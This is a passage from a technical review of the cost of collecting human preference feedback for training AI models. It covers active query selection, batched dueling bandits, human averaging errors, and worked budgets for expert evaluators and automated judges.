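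Oh and colleagues trained four models with up to seven billion parameters to be harmless, to be helpful or to follow instructions. Reward models and language models from the GPT-5 family supplied the preferences in place of people. Actively choosing which comparisons to label did not consistently increase how often these substitutes preferred the trained model to its starting point, and it made each cycle of choosing, labelling and training take about 20 times as long. Oh and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model needs little steering and that its own answers already vary enough, so almost any sample of them is informative.

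Active choice did help one fragile model. When Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness on random pairs, its accuracy on general tests fell by an average of 10 or 12 points, depending on the judge. The results varied widely because only some training runs collapsed. With active choice, the average change was less than half a point. The added computing time could be worthwhile to avoid such collapses, or if human answers were expensive and the method saved many of them, but most of these tests offered no such savings.

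Active choice looks much better in a simulation of robots that learn from a single user. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Park and Collins, 2026) deals with assistive devices such as exoskeletons, which people wear to make walking easier. The user tries a new setting and says whether it is better than the previous one. A computer learns how each setting affects the user, such as how much energy walking takes, and how much the user values each effect.

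A standard method, based on mutual information, chooses the setting whose comparison should reveal the most about the user's values. Park and Collins's method also considers whether the device can reliably produce the intended effect. It predicts how much each trial would reduce uncertainty about a group of settings that the user might like about as much as the previous one. The learned model is then tested on how well it predicts the user's preferences on new pairs, drawn in equal numbers from several ranges of difficulty.

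| How the computer chooses questions | Questions until 10% of predictions are wrong |
|---|---|
| At random | 958 |
| Mutual information | 563 |
| Park and Collins's method | 413 |

At two minutes per question, asking 545 fewer questions than random choice saves about 18 hours. The remaining 413 still take nearly 14 hours, which is a lot to ask of one person. Pairs with small differences in reward cause most of this work. If the test leaves them out, Park and Collins need only about 50 questions, or 100 minutes.

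The mutual-information method did worse than choosing questions at random when the model had to cover the largest number of effects. Park and Collins attribute this to questions about poorly explored combinations, where the surviving models disagree mainly because they have too little data to predict the answer. Any rule that selects questions by disagreement can waste questions in this way.

They also tested what happens when the makers choose the wrong features. Leaving out an effect that users cared about sharply increased the errors, while adding irrelevant effects did only modest harm. A weighted sum of the effects never reached the 10% target, because the simulated users' values were not linear. AURORA can use more flexible functions, but APPO's guarantee requires a weighted sum. A small d doesn't help if the features can't describe what people want.

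All 30 users in the main comparison were simulated. The computer modeled them with the same kind of smooth curves used to generate them, although the method also worked with three other kinds of simulated user. Unlike the language models in Oh and colleagues' experiments, the computer starts with no information about the user, and every question requires a new physical trial. This may be why the choice of questions matters more here, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

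### How many rounds of questions

AURORA and APPO wait for each answer before they choose the next question. This works with one evaluator, but in a team of 20 it would leave 19 idle. The makers would rather send out many questions at once and collect the answers before deciding what to ask next.

Researchers call such a set of questions a batch, which is easy to confuse with the batch size M within one comparison. The term *round* is clearer, and B is the number of rounds. A thousand questions about single trajectories (M = 1) can be sent in one round (B = 1) or one at a time (B = 1,000).

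Agarwal, Ghuge and Nagarajan (2022), in *Batched Dueling Bandits*, prove how few rounds are enough to choose among K unrelated actions. Their simplest algorithm compares every remaining pair of actions equally often in each round, then drops any action that has clearly lost to another. The number of comparisons per pair grows by a factor of T^(1/B) each round, where T is the total number of comparisons and B is the number of rounds. For T = 100,000, the factor is 316 with two rounds, 4.2 with eight and 2.1 with sixteen.

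The faster the rounds grow, the more answers can be wasted before the learner can react. Suppose a pair needs 150 answers. If the rounds double in size, one round will contain between 150 and 300 answers for that pair, which limits the waste. If they grow by a factor of 316, the pair may get 316 answers in the first round, but another pair that needs 400 must wait for a round of 100,000.

The bound on regret is accordingly proportional to T^(1/B). Once B is about log T, the factor is a small constant, and the bound nearly matches those for algorithms that react to every answer. Agarwal and colleagues also prove that every algorithm with B rounds has a regret of at least the order of

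K × T^(1/B) / (B² × g)

on some problem, where g is the smallest probability gap between the best action and another. Good results with two or three rounds are therefore impossible in general when T is large.

The simplest algorithm compares all pairs, so its bound grows with K². Agarwal, Ghuge and Nagarajan (2022), in *An Asymptotically Optimal Batched Algorithm for the Dueling Bandit Problem*, reduce this for long runs. In each round, their algorithm picks the action that has clearly beaten the most others and compares the beaten actions only with it. Any action it hasn't beaten is still compared with all the remaining ones, in case that action is the true winner. With about log T rounds, the part of the regret that grows with T is proportional to K, as it is for the best algorithms that react to every answer. The algorithm assumes only that a Condorcet winner exists. They also show that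 no algorithm can achieve a similar result with fewer than about log T / log log T rounds.

The experiments in *Batched Dueling Bandits* used T = 100,000 and four datasets, including comparisons of six search-ranking methods and of 16 kinds of sushi. With B = 16, one batched algorithm did about as well as the best algorithm that reacts to every answer, and it beat another such algorithm on three of the four datasets. The batched algorithm splits most rounds in two, so it can need up to 33 exchanges with the evaluators, compared with 100,000 for the algorithms that react to every answer.

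A single pair of actions needs even fewer rounds if the makers set a tolerance. Suppose they don't care about probability gaps below 0.05 and allow a 5% chance of error. They can collect answers in up to five rounds, checking the totals after 58, 115, 230, 461 and 921 answers, with a 1% chance of error at each check. At the first four checks, they stop only if the lead is large enough by Hoeffding's inequality. At the last, they adopt whichever action is ahead. One fixed round would take 600 answers, but a pair with a gap of 0.2 usually needs only one or two of the five rounds, which means 58 or 115 answers.

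These results treat actions as unrelated. When actions share features, a round made up of the most uncertain pairs can contain near-duplicates, several of which a single answer would have settled. APPO's measure of uncertainty can help avoid this because it depends only on which pairs people judge, not on their answers. An algorithm can choose one pair, update the uncertainty as if the answer had arrived, and then choose the next. REGIME plans all its questions this way and needs only one round, but it can't drop an action partway through if it turns out to be hopeless.

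## What the bounds imply for paying experts

Batching reduces the number of questions only if people can judge the average of a batch. Zhang and colleagues assume that an evaluator can look at several responses from each policy and decide which policy is better on average. They write that this "should not be essentially harder" than comparing single trajectories unless the batches are "unbearably large". Psychologists have tested a similar ability with numbers, shapes and pictures.

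### How well people average

Brezis, Bronfman and Usher (2015), in *Adaptive Spontaneous Transitions between Two Mechanisms of Numerical Averaging*, showed 36 people sequences of 4, 8 or 16 two-digit numbers, at two numbers a second, and asked for the average. The typical error hardly changed with the length of the sequence. It was 7.35 for four numbers, 8.1 for eight and 7.5 for sixteen. If people had misread each number a little and then averaged correctly, the error would have halved between 4 numbers and 16. Brezis and colleagues suggest that people calculate when there are four numbers and go by a general impression when there are sixteen. At ten numbers a second, which leaves no time to calculate, the error fell steadily, but only from 10 to 8.5.

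Rosenbaum, Glickman and Usher (2021), in *Extracting Summary Statistics of Rapid Numerical Sequences*, found a similar pattern with 25 students. The error fell by 8%, from 8.08 for six numbers to 7.4 for twelve. Independent errors would have produced a 29% fall. If we split the squared error roughly into a constant part and a part proportional to 1/M, the constant part makes up about 80% of the squared error at twelve numbers.

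If a person's error in judging a batch doesn't shrink as the batch grows, larger batches can't reduce the number of questions below a certain minimum. Bradley–Terry noise has the same effect. Suppose a person misjudges each batch average by 7.5 points, independently on the two sides. The error in the difference is then about 10.6 points, and detecting a true gap of one point takes about 1,060 questions by Hoeffding's formula, even if the batches are so large that their true averages hardly vary. This estimate may be too high, because some of the error probably comes from turning an impression into a number, which a comparison doesn't require, and any error that affects both sides equally cancels.

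An expert's work is more like judging quality than judging numbers. According to *The pleasure of multiple images*, people who rate the combined pleasure of two images report the average of the two. The paper also cites research on other kinds of averages, in which people's reports vary about as much for a large set as for a single item. This again suggests that the error comes from the judgement as a whole.

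People may also use only part of what they see. *Exaggerated groups* estimates that its participants effectively used two to four items from sets of up to 14. It also cites a curve, fitted to 20 published studies, on which the effective number grows as the set size to the power 0.58. By that curve, an evaluator shown a batch of 16 trajectories would effectively use about five. An otherwise exact evaluator would then need about three times as many questions as the formula predicts for batches of 16, and would have to read about three times as much.

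Other experiments had better results. In *Fast ensemble representations for abstract visual impressions*, people used information from more than four objects when they rated how lifelike a set of objects was. *Evidence for a Global Sampling Process in Extraction of Summary Statistics* estimates that people are about 60% efficient at averaging the sizes of 9 or 16 shapes, relative to a particular model of noisy averaging.

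#### Errors that larger batches make worse

Random errors increase the number of questions needed, but a systematic error can lead the makers to choose the wrong action. A minority of Rosenbaum and colleagues' participants seemed to average only the smallest and the largest number. In the version of the jackpot example where the jackpot is 2 instead of 10, the risky action averages 0.65, so the steady action, worth 1, is better. Someone who averages the extremes would value any batch with a jackpot at (2 + 0.5)/2 = 1.25 and prefer the risky action. With 20 trajectories a side, the risky batch contains a jackpot 88% of the time, and a larger batch is more likely to contain one.

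Evaluators can be drawn to variability itself. In *A circuit mechanism for decision-making biases and NMDA receptor hypofunction*, Cavanagh, Lam and colleagues (2020) had two monkeys compare two series of eight bars and choose the one with the taller average, or on other trials the shorter average. Over nearly 30,000 trials the monkeys favoured the more variable series, as people had done in earlier experiments. The spread of the bars had 17% as much weight in their choices as the average. If an evaluator weighed rewards this way, the risky action in the original jackpot example, with a standard deviation of 2.8, would get a bonus of about 0.49. This is more than the value gap of 0.45, so the risky action could be worse by that gap and still look better.

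Cavanagh and colleagues also mention a "frequent winner" bias found earlier in people, though these monkeys didn't show it. When people see two series side by side, they favour the one that wins more of the individual pairings. In the jackpot example the steady action wins nine pairings in ten, so this bias would cause the mistake that batching is meant to correct. Makers who show batches side by side could at least shuffle each batch and not line up the trajectories in pairs.

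These experiments used digits, bars and pictures that people can grasp within a second. An expert who reads ten medical answers has more time and can take notes, but must also remember far more. The results can't give an error rate for expert work, but they make it unsafe to assume perfect averaging.

### Longer clips and groups of answers

Christiano and colleagues varied the length of the clips that people compared. In their simulated robot tasks, longer clips were much more helpful per clip but much less helpful per frame. With single frames, they would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results. They chose the shortest clips for which viewing time was proportional to length. Larger batches involve the same trade-off, since experts answer fewer questions but watch more material for the same amount of learning. Unlike a batch of separate runs, though, a longer clip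 also adds context because it shows one continuous piece of behaviour.

In *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) extended DPO to compare groups of k answers instead of single answers. Their method, mDPO, uses the average score of each group in place of the score of one answer. In the experiment most relevant to batch size, they took five answers per prompt from a large model, Llama 3-70B, and five from the smaller Llama 3-8B, and always labelled the large model's group as better. These labels are noisy for single pairs, because any one answer from the large model may be the worse of the two. Models trained on groups generally beat models trained on single pairs, and larger groups mostly did better, up to k = 5.

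In a further experiment, GPT-4o judged the groups as a stand-in for noise-free labels, using a fifth of the data and groups of up to three. With these labels, groups had no clear advantage over single answers. The automatic labels were much worse than GPT-4o's, although the difference narrowed as the groups grew. This is a reason to pay experts for careful judgements of single pairs before paying them to judge groups. But no person judged a group in this experiment, so it can't show how reliable people's judgements of groups would be.

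Wang, Zhao and colleagues argue that the chance of ranking two groups correctly rises, at least approximately, with the size of the groups. They need the qualification because the winning chance in the jackpot example drops from 85% to 61% when the batch size grows from 18 to 20.

Comparing groups is necessary when the desired quality belongs to the group. If a model has to pick a random digit, a 3 is no better than a 5, and only a set of picks can show whether the model picks one digit too often. After training on about 3,000 pairs of groups, mDPO produced more evenly spread numbers than ordinary DPO on 80% of test prompts. In an image experiment with groups of six, an index of gender diversity rose to 0.353, compared with 0.283 for single-image training. The formulas for batch size don't apply here, because the value of such a group isn't the average of the values of its members.

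Some methods described in terms of sets don't require anyone to judge a set. *Multi-Preference Optimization* (2024) starts from a dataset in which each of four answers to a prompt already has its own score. In one version of the method, the computer contrasts the highest-scoring answer with the other three. An evaluator would only need to score answers one at a time.

### What one answer takes

Measured answering times are scarce. Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, timed online workers who saw a list of words and either picked the most positive word or ranked the whole list. In both tasks they also had to mark which words were positive, for the chosen word or for all of them. After removing people who failed attention checks, they had 83 participants for picking and 63 for ranking. Picking one word from a list of length L took about

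4.01 + 0.63 × L seconds,

and ranking the list took about −0.32 + 4.41 × L seconds. (The negative constant has no meaning of its own; it comes from fitting a straight line.)

They combined these times with simulations of how many questions a computer needs to classify words correctly 75% of the time. The simulated answers came from real ratings of the words. The last column below is the number of questions multiplied by the time per question.

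| Question | Seconds each | Questions needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 4.4 | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick one of four words and label it | 6.5 | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four words and label them | 17.3 | 191 | 55 minutes |

Ranking words needs 85% fewer questions than labelling them but takes only 42% less time, and asking people to pick one word from a list is slightly faster overall. When people picked one word, a list of three gave the most information per second. Ranking kept improving up to ten words, the longest list considered, and cut the time by more than 57%. The best type of question depends on how long people take to read the items compared with how long they take to answer. Reading a word takes almost no time, so most of the time spent ranking goes to putting the words in order. An expert who has spent ten minutes reading four reports could probably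 rank them in little extra time.

The total wages in published experiments can be very low. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage. The computing for one Atari game cost about $25. They concluded in 2017 that there was little left to gain from reducing the number of comparisons, because labor already cost about as much as computing. This conclusion holds for clips of one or two seconds judged by non-experts.

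### A worked budget

Suppose the reward difference between two actions follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of σ = 1 and a value gap of Δ = 0.1, and δ = 0.05. For an exact evaluator, the formula from the discussion of batch size gives about 941/M questions and 1,880 answers read in total. For a Bradley–Terry evaluator, the total is about 2,400 + 941/M questions, where 2,400 is the noise floor.

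To convert these numbers into time, suppose that comparing two batches takes as long as picking one word from a list of 2M words. Each question then takes about four seconds plus 0.63 seconds per trajectory. At M = 1 the total is 5.3 seconds, close to the three to five seconds that Christiano and colleagues' contractors took.

| Batch size M | Seconds per question | Questions, exact evaluator | Time | Questions, Bradley–Terry person | Time |
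|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 | 945 | 83 minutes | 3,340 | 4.9 hours |
| 4 | 9.1 | 239 | 36 minutes | 2,630 | 6.6 hours |
| 10 | 16.6 | 98 | 27 minutes | 2,490 | 11.5 hours |
| 25 | 35.5 | 41 | 24 minutes | 2,430 | 24 hours |
| 100 | 130 | 13 | 28 minutes | 2,410 | 87 hours |

The exact evaluator is fastest with batches of about 25 to 30 trajectories, and the Bradley–Terry person is fastest with single trajectories. But if a batch of M trajectories is worth only M^0.58 trajectories, even an evaluator with no other noise should get much smaller batches. The best batch size is then about 0.69 times the ratio of the fixed time to the reading time, or roughly four trajectories.

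#### Specialists

Specialists take longer and are paid more. If an expert earns $60 an hour and needs two minutes to read each answer and one minute to compare two answers and record a verdict, a question with one answer on each side takes five minutes and costs $5. These figures are illustrative, and the total cost changes in proportion to the pay.

| Evaluator | Value gap | Questions | Hours | Cost |
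|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.1 | 945 | 79 | $4,700 |
| Exact | 0.05 | 3,770 | 314 | $18,800 |
| Bradley–Terry | 0.1 | 3,340 | 278 | $16,700 |
| Bradley–Terry | 0.05 | 13,350 | 1,113 | $66,800 |

Halving the gap quadruples the cost. Choosing a better batch size reduces this increase only slightly. With the word-list times, the exact evaluator's best batch size doubles from about 31 to 62, and the time rises by a factor of 3.6 instead of 4.

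Under the Bradley–Terry model, at the same gap of 0.1, the expert costs about 470 times as much as an online worker on the minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. The expert earns eight times as much an hour and takes 57 times as long per question. Shortening what the expert has to read may therefore save more than hiring someone at a lower wage, as long as the shorter version still contains what matters.

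The best batch size depends on which evaluator model is right. For an exact expert, batches of nine are best, but single answers cost only 18% more. For a Bradley–Terry expert, single answers are best, and batches of nine take 1,540 hours instead of 278. Makers who don't know how noisy their experts are should therefore start with small batches, unless they suspect rare successes or accidents that would make single comparisons misleading.

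The costs so far are for one pair of actions. For a policy with 100 situations and three actions in each, a knockout tournament takes 200 duels. Keeping the overall chance of error at 5% raises the number of questions per duel to about 9,240 if every gap is 0.1, for a total of 1.8 million questions and $9.2 million. The 62,000 preferences in the chatbot dataset that Ji and colleagues used would cost about $310,000 at the same $5 each. A budget of that size could not cover every situation separately, which is why practical systems use answers about one situation to predict answers about others.

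#### How many different experts

The formulas treat all answers as independent, as if each came from a new person. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues point out that context and fatigue can break this assumption. Lasting differences between experts also break it. In the example with a 0.1 gap, a Bradley–Terry expert picks the better action in about 52% of single comparisons. Suppose 52% is only the average, and individual experts' chances vary around it with a standard deviation of five percentage points. Some experts then favour the worse action, and asking them more questions only confirms that preference.

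With ten experts, the average of their personal chances has a standard error of 1.6 points, and the lead to be detected is only 2.1 points. By the normal approximation, the makers need at least 16 experts to be 95% sure of the right result, however many questions each one answers. Published agreement rates don't show whether this is a problem. Two experts may disagree often because they want different things, which only more experts can average out, or because both are unsure, in which case more answers from the same experts can help. To distinguish these causes, the makers can give some experts the same pair twice, with enough time in between that they don't remember it.

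### Where to save

The ways to reduce the cost change different terms in the formula. The table shows how each one affects the number of single comparisons when σ = 1 and Δ = 0.1.

| Change | Exact evaluator | Bradley–Terry evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| None | 941 | 3,340 |
| Same starting situation on both sides removes half of σ² | 471 | 2,870 |
| Experts score each answer and a computer averages | 599 | 2,570 |
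| Training makes the evaluator twice as sensitive | 941 | 1,540 |
| Tolerance of 0.2 instead of 0.1 | 235 | 834 |

If one robot starts with a crowded table and the other with an almost empty one, part of the difference in reward comes from the tables. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by starting both batches from the same situation. For language models, the equivalent is comparing answers to the same prompt. Christiano and colleagues used clips that generally began in different situations, and they say this makes people's answers harder to interpret. Removing half of the variance in reward cuts the bill by half for an exact evaluator, but by only 14% for a person whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, because most of the noise is in that person's choices. The saving could be larger if matched pairs are also easier to judge.

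**Scores.** A verdict contains at most one bit. Replacing it with a numerical score removes the factor of π/2 that one-bit answers add for an exact evaluator. Scores also remove the need for batches, because a computer averages them. The figure of 2,570 for the noisy evaluator assumes that each score has the same random error as the private value in Zhang and Ying's explanation of the Bradley–Terry model. If the standard deviation of the error in a score is above about 1.5 units of reward, comparisons are cheaper.

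Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because people gave them much more consistently than absolute scores. With artificial feedback, which has no human inconsistency, comparisons still worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari games, neither was consistently better. A scale with a fixed top can also hide the value of rare successes, since a success worth 10 and one worth 100 both get the top score.

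Training that doubles an evaluator's sensitivity halves the lead they need to be equally sure. In the example, this saves 1,800 questions, or 150 hours of specialist time, so a few days of training would save more time than it took if it had that effect. Training can't bring the number below the 941 questions that an exact evaluator needs. It can also reduce carelessness. In fitting their reward model, Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, even when the right choice is obvious. Such lapses shrink the probability gap by a tenth and raise the number of questions by 23%.

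Accepting a loss of 0.2 instead of 0.1 cuts the cost by three quarters for either evaluator. No other change in the table saves as much for both, and it only requires deciding which differences matter. Raising the permitted error δ from 5% to 10% saves only 23%.

#### Cheaper people and automated judges

A cheaper evaluator is worthwhile only if the lower price makes up for the extra answers needed. An evaluator who needs twice the gap in value between two options to be as sure as an expert which is better would have to answer about 10,500 questions instead of 3,340, so the price per answer must be less than 32% of the expert's.

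An automated judge can be cheaper still, but it may have a consistent bias, such as favouring longer answers. If the bias adds 0.15 to the worse action's estimated reward, a true gap of 0.1 becomes a deficit of 0.05 for the better action, and more verdicts will only make the makers more confident in the wrong choice. They need human answers to check whether the bias is smaller than the gap, and the number needed again grows with the inverse square of the gap. The check is worth its cost if the same correction applies to many later comparisons.

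The makers can also use the judge without trusting it, by having it compare a very large number of pairs, having people compare a small random sample of them, and using that sample to correct the judge's result. If each of the two possible verdicts comes up about half the time and the judge agrees with people in a fraction *a* of cases, the correlation between its verdicts and theirs is 2*a* − 1. With the best weighting, the fraction of human answers saved is the square of that correlation, which is 64% at 90% agreement, 25% at 75% and 9% at 65%.

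No judge can agree closely with a noisy evaluator. In the Bradley–Terry example, even a judge that always picked the better of two answers would agree with the person only about 68% of the time, and would reduce the number of human answers needed by about 12%. The correction removes chance variation in which pairs people saw, but not the randomness in their choices.

Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, build a similar correction into the training of language models. Their method, variance-reduced preference optimisation (VRPO), fits an auxiliary model that predicts people's preferences. The training loss, which measures how badly the main model fits the data, then has three parts:

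1. the usual loss on each human answer;
2. minus the loss that the auxiliary model predicts for the same pair;
3. plus the loss it predicts on average over new pairs from the model that wrote the original answers.

If the makers know which model wrote the answers, the last two parts cancel on average, so a poor auxiliary model doesn't bias the result. If the auxiliary model is good, they also remove much of the random variation in which answers the language model wrote. Ye and colleagues prove that this lowers the variance of the fitted parameters in large samples when the main preference model is wrong, for example because real preferences don't follow a Bradley–Terry curve. There is no gain if the main model is correct, or if the language model always writes the same answer to a prompt.

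On a public dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless answers, judges preferred VRPO's responses to those of the existing methods 77% to 81% of the time. These win rates don't measure how many human answers VRPO saves. With or without VRPO, the variance falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of human answers, so halving the error takes four times as many answers.

### What a bound can and cannot forecast

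Makers can rely on a bound for the ratio between two numbers of answers. If they have measured a gap of 0.2 with 1,000 answers and next want to detect a gap of 0.1 in similar material, they should plan for about 4,000, because halving the gap quadruples the number of answers whatever the constant in front of the formula. Bounds are also useful for comparing designs, such as single answers and batches of nine, as long as both calculations use the same inequality and the same model of the evaluator. Otherwise a difference between the results may come from the proofs rather than the designs.

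The constant in a bound is a poor estimate of what experts will cost. Hoeffding's inequality can overstate the cost by more than a factor of two even if every assumption holds, but lapses, biases and lasting disagreements between experts raise the actual cost.

Results with real evaluators also differ from the worked example. In the example, a Bradley–Terry person must give 3,340 answers to choose between two actions, while Christiano and colleagues trained a robot on a whole task with 700. Their fitted reward function could use each answer in many situations, and many of the clips people compared probably differed by much more than the example's two actions. Human answers were between half as useful and just as useful as artificial answers based on the true reward in all but one of the robot tasks, where they were more useful. Human noise therefore at most about doubled the number of answers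 needed in the robot tasks, compared with a factor of 3.5 in the worked example. In most of the Atari games, human answers often did about as well as 40% fewer artificial ones.

A small pilot doesn't narrow the forecast much. If the better action wins 120 of 200 pilot comparisons, its true chance of winning could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 67%. Hoeffding's formula then gives a range of about 50 to 1,450 questions, so a tolerance is a safer basis for the budget.
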